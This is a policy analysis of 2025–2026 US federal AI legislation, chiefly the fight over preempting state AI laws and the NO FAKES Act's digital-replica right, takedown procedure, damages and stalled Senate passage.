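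Blackburn supported the order. Eight days later she announced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a bill to write the order into law. In her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she praised Trump for seeking federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". But according to Cruz, Trump had called the five-year moratorium "a terrific agreement".

Blackburn's draft bill, released on 18 March 2026, contains versions of the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act. It would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and let people sue over defective AI systems. It would also end Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use.

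Blackburn's bill would preempt much less than "one federal rulebook" suggests. The December version would have displaced state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risks. It would also have "largely" displaced state laws on digital replicas, according to the National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). The ELVIS Act is one such law, though "largely" allows exceptions. The March draft keeps all "generally applicable" state laws. Brenda Leong, a lawyer interviewed in Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, expected state requirements for bias audits and transparency to mostly survive. States could still go further than the federal rules on child safety.

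Two days after the draft, the White House published a framework that asked for broader preemption and lighter duties. States could not regulate the development of AI, or penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. According to the law firm Steptoe, state laws on child safety, fraud and consumer protection would still stand. The framework left the copyright question to the courts. The White House and Blackburn both wanted a national law, but hers would have required far more of companies.

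### The 2026 package

In June 2026 the two sides tried to negotiate a trade, with Blackburn leading talks on a bill that would override some state AI laws in exchange for enacting the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements. Her spokesperson told Axios that the bill would not be "blanket pre-emption" (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026). *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) described a three-year block on state regulation, but Axios reported that period as part of a separate House bill, so the two proposals may have been confused.

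The trade fit Blackburn's position that federal protections must come before preemption, but only loosely, because the package could have overridden state laws on one subject, such as the safety of advanced models, in exchange for federal laws on another, such as children's use of social media. The extent of this mismatch depended on the list of preempted laws, which the negotiators found the hardest part.

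Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported on 24 June that White House officials disagreed over how many state laws to override. Children's safety groups disliked overriding any. Some supporters of preemption also disliked the bargain. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that Americans would give up their freedom to speak online in exchange.

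The House was another obstacle because the children's safety bill it passed at the end of June lacked a "duty of care", which Blackburn considered essential. This duty would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from features such as endless scrolling. Congress did not pass the package, and by 30 September Blackburn was trying to pass the NO FAKES Act by itself in the Senate, where Cruz blocked it.

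A separate group of senators had drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe AI models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the group's talks had stalled by late September. That month, California's governor signed more AI bills, covering chatbots, AI auditors and the use of AI to fire workers.

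### Preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a general law preempting state AI rules, but the administration has continued to press the states in other ways. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Alan Butler's organization, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

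Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the original, but no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A lawsuit may therefore lead a state to weaken its law even if no court finds that federal law overrides it, although Colorado's legislature may have had other reasons for the change.

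Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. The leading bill there is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard that would leave stricter state laws in place. Blackburn's March draft had already taken that approach to child safety.

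## The NO FAKES Act from 2025 to November 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act without a dissenting vote. Cruz then stopped it on the Senate floor on 30 September and again on 17 November.

Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis published a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023, introduced the bill in 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025 as S. 1367. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts S. 4591, introduced on 20 May 2026, as the fourth version. The Judiciary Committee's intellectual property subcommittee held a hearing on the draft in April 2024, a year before the privacy subcommittee's hearing. The six witnesses at the 2024 hearing urged senators to balance artists' control over their likenesses against free speech, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026).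 Supporters of the 2024 bill included Disney, Universal Music, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI.

Sixteen senators, eight from each party, sponsored the 2026 bill when Coons introduced it. María Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, are among the sponsors of the House version.

### The right and who holds it

The current text, which the committee approved, is printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. The definition applies only if the person did not perform in the work or if someone materially altered the character of their performance. It excludes human impressionists and probably cartoons.

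The bill's property right belongs to everyone, famous or not. People can license it but cannot sell it while they are alive, and creditors cannot take it in bankruptcy. A license can last at most ten years and must be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license can last at most five years, needs court approval, and ends when the minor turns 18. None of these limits applies if a union agreement covers digital replicas. A film or recording made under a license can stay in circulation after the license expires, so the ten-year limit mainly restricts new uses.

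After a person's death the right passes to their heirs for ten years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show recent authorized public use of the voice or likeness. Having an old record or film on sale is enough, so the estate of almost any successful performer can renew easily. The right also covers people who died before the bill becomes law. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his estate could hold a federal right until 2047 if it registered in time and kept renewing. This part of the bill does more for estates' income than for the victims of fraud and abuse whom its sponsors usually mention.

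### Who would be liable

The bill would make people liable for making an unauthorized replica available to the public, but not for creating one in private. An ordinary user would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out.

The maker of an AI tool is liable in narrower circumstances. The tool must be designed primarily to copy specific, identified people without permission, have little other commercial use, or be promoted by its maker for such copying. An app sold as a generator of one singer's voice would probably qualify. The voice-cloning services that Consumer Reports tested probably would not, because they have legitimate uses such as narration and do not target anyone in particular. The bill therefore protects the makers of most tools with both harmful and legitimate uses, even if a tool's only check on consent is a checkbox.

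Blackburn has defended the bill as a tool against online scams. It would probably reach only scams that someone posts, such as a fake celebrity advertisement on a social network, because using a replica in a private phone call does not make it available to the public.

A platform has no general duty to look for replicas. It becomes liable after it receives a proper complaint or a court order and fails to act, or if it deliberately avoids receiving one. Section 230 would not protect the platform, because the bill is written to count as an intellectual property law, and Section 230 has an exception for such laws.

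### A cloned song, from upload to dispute

Suppose a user posts a new song on YouTube in the cloned voice of a living singer, who has not agreed to it.

1. The singer complains to the agent whom YouTube has registered with the Copyright Office. A record label with an exclusive contract can also complain. The complaint must identify the singer and the song's location, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that none of the bill's exceptions applies.
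2. YouTube removes the song "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tells both sides. The bill sets no deadline in hours, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
3. YouTube must also remove matching copies that users upload afterwards. It finds them with a digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file or recording. This duty does not extend to copies that were already on the site, so the singer would have to report those separately. An altered copy might also escape, depending on how the fingerprint works.
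4. The user, who says the song is a parody, sends a counter-notice. They must sign it in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, give their contact details and accept that a federal court can hear the case.
5. If YouTube decides to restore the song, it sends the singer a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days. If the singer sues during that time, the song stays down while the case proceeds.

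The bill would not require YouTube to restore the song. It sets rules for when a platform "opts to replace" the material, with a minimum wait but no maximum. Uploaders have more protection under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. They can sign a counter-notice electronically, and a platform that wants protection from the uploader's claims generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

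### Damages

If YouTube ignored the complaint, the singer could sue. The bill sets fixed damages, which depend on who broke the law.

| Violator | Fixed damages for a replica |
|---|---|
| An individual, such as the uploader | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
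| Any other organization | $25,000 per work |

A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply owes $5,000 per copy, so it reaches the $750,000 cap at 150 copies. Displays and transmissions also count, so a court might find that 150 plays of a single upload would be enough to reach it. The cap is thirty times what a platform that had tried to comply would owe for the same song, which gives platforms a strong reason to register an agent and process complaints.

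The cap applies only to the fixed damages. A victim can instead claim their actual losses plus the violator's profits, if the total is higher, and a court can add punitive damages for deliberate violations. A plaintiff who wins also recovers their legal fees, but a defendant who wins recovers them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith.

### State laws

The bill would preempt state claims over digital replicas in an "expressive work", a term it does not define. But it would leave in place any state replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025. It would also let states keep passing laws about sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

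Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore remain in force, and the bill meets Blackburn's condition for limiting the states. It does less for platforms such as YouTube that want uniform rules, because it would leave existing differences among state laws and mostly prevent new ones.

### Changes since the 2025 bill

In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the sponsors list three main changes to the bill: the counter-notice procedure, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical fixes for music streaming.

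The counter-notice and the streaming fixes closely match requests in the Digital Media Association's letter to the subcommittee. Under the current text, a streaming service without a significant amount of user-uploaded music avoids liability if it removes a replica promptly after learning of it. The duty to keep removed material from reappearing applies to music services only for songs that users upload. The sponsors did not adopt the narrower definition of a replica that the association also wanted.

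The library exemption covers nonprofit libraries and archives that are open to the public or to outside researchers, along with accredited nonprofit schools and universities acting without a commercial purpose. It also protects their employees. An independent researcher would have to rely on the general exception for scholarship. A web archive might also have trouble qualifying, because a library's collection must consist of lawfully acquired or licensed material.

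Coons and Blackburn made further changes during the committee's review through the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which replaced the whole text introduced in May. Characters that players create or customize inside a video game no longer count as user uploads. Software that invents a face can also produce an accidental resemblance to a real person. Under the new text, nobody is liable for publishing a replica whose resemblance to a real person is purely coincidental, provided that the person is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value.

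### The free-speech dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against the bill before the committee vote. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argued that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organization, also opposes the bill.

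The sponsors reply mainly by pointing to the bill's exceptions. A news or sports program can use a replica that is relevant to its subject. Documentaries and biographical works can use one, even with some fictionalization, unless it creates a false impression that the person took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are also exempt, as are fleeting uses. None of the exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

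Cruz has asked whether the bill could reach the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares on social media, or the work of satirical sites such as *The Onion*. Most such material would probably be safe in court. The satire exception requires a use to be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", but both conditions are vague, and a judge could disagree with a satirist about either. Labeling a video as AI-made is not a defense by itself, although it might help a documentary maker show that nobody was misled. The First Amendment strongly protects political satire, which would limit how narrowly a judge could read the exception.

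The takedown procedure is harder to defend, because it operates before any judge has looked at the material. A platform that leaves up a disputed video risks $25,000 and the other side's legal fees. The bill imposes no penalty for removing the video, even if the video was plainly lawful. One clause limits liability to actual damages for platforms that reasonably believe a video "does not qualify as a digital replica". But a realistic AI parody of a senator is still a digital replica, so the clause as written does not help a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes the parody is protected satire.

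The sponsors can point out that the bill penalizes false complaints more heavily than copyright law does. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a complaint owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. These penalties should discourage record labels and celebrities from sending automated complaints in bulk.

But the same penalty applies to counter-notices. An individual who posts an unlawful replica faces fixed damages of $5,000, but contesting its removal without properly considering the law could cost $25,000. An amateur parodist without a lawyer would have good reason to give up, even with a strong case, and having to visit a notary makes giving up more likely.

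The bill also lets someone who has complained about a replica ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, without a judge first considering whether the material was a parody. Victims of anonymous abuse need some way to identify the person they want to sue, but a politician could use the same power to find out who made an unflattering video.

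On balance, the critics have a better case against the procedure than against the right. Congress could meet some of their objections fairly easily by requiring platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice, allowing electronic signatures, and extending the reasonable-belief clause to the exceptions. These changes would preserve the central protection for singers and other victims, although victims would sometimes have to sue sooner to keep a replica offline.

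### The committee vote and Cruz's objections

The full Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, by a unanimous voice vote according to Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight. Cruz supported the bill in committee, but he was already raising First Amendment concerns at the markup, as were fellow Republicans Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Padilla, a Democrat, drew attention to the obligations the bill places on platforms.

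The recording industry said the vote showed broad consensus. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) also claimed that the White House supported the bill in its legislative framework for AI. Over the summer, however, the bill was tied up in the talks on the preemption package. Cruz told Trump at an Oval Office meeting that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting.

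On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected, saying the bill was not ready, and offered to work with Blackburn on it. He noted that his own TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only major AI bill to have become law in this Congress. The day before, he had blocked a different AI safety bill in the same way.

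Coons replied that this was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and markup. Few AI bills had gone through as much scrutiny, but passing it by unanimous consent would have skipped a floor debate and a recorded vote, and three committee members had raised free-speech concerns three months earlier. Cruz's concerns were reasonable, though they are hard to separate from his long dispute with Blackburn over AI rules.

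After Cruz objected, Senate leaders could still have scheduled floor time for the bill, and supporters would then have needed 60 votes to end debate. The bill had eight sponsors from each party and might well have received those votes. But floor time is scarce, and leaders seldom set aside several days for a bill that its sponsors hoped to pass in minutes. Cruz objected again on 17 November, two weeks after the midterm elections.

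### The bill in December 2026

Any bill that has not passed both chambers and gone to the president lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it would need a new committee vote.

Three of the four senators who began work on the bill are leaving the Senate. Blackburn and Klobuchar will become governors, and Tillis did not run for another term, so Coons is the most likely to lead a new version. Several other 2026 sponsors have terms that run past January, including the Democrats Schiff, Blumenthal, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii and Peter Welch of Vermont. Welch joined Blackburn in April 2026 for a meeting with more than twenty artists who support the bill. Among Republicans, Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma could take over Blackburn's role.

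Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so they will decide which bills get time on the Senate floor. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, but as a senator he can still object to unanimous consent. A new version of the bill would need either his agreement or enough floor time to overcome his opposition, and at least some Republican votes to reach 60.
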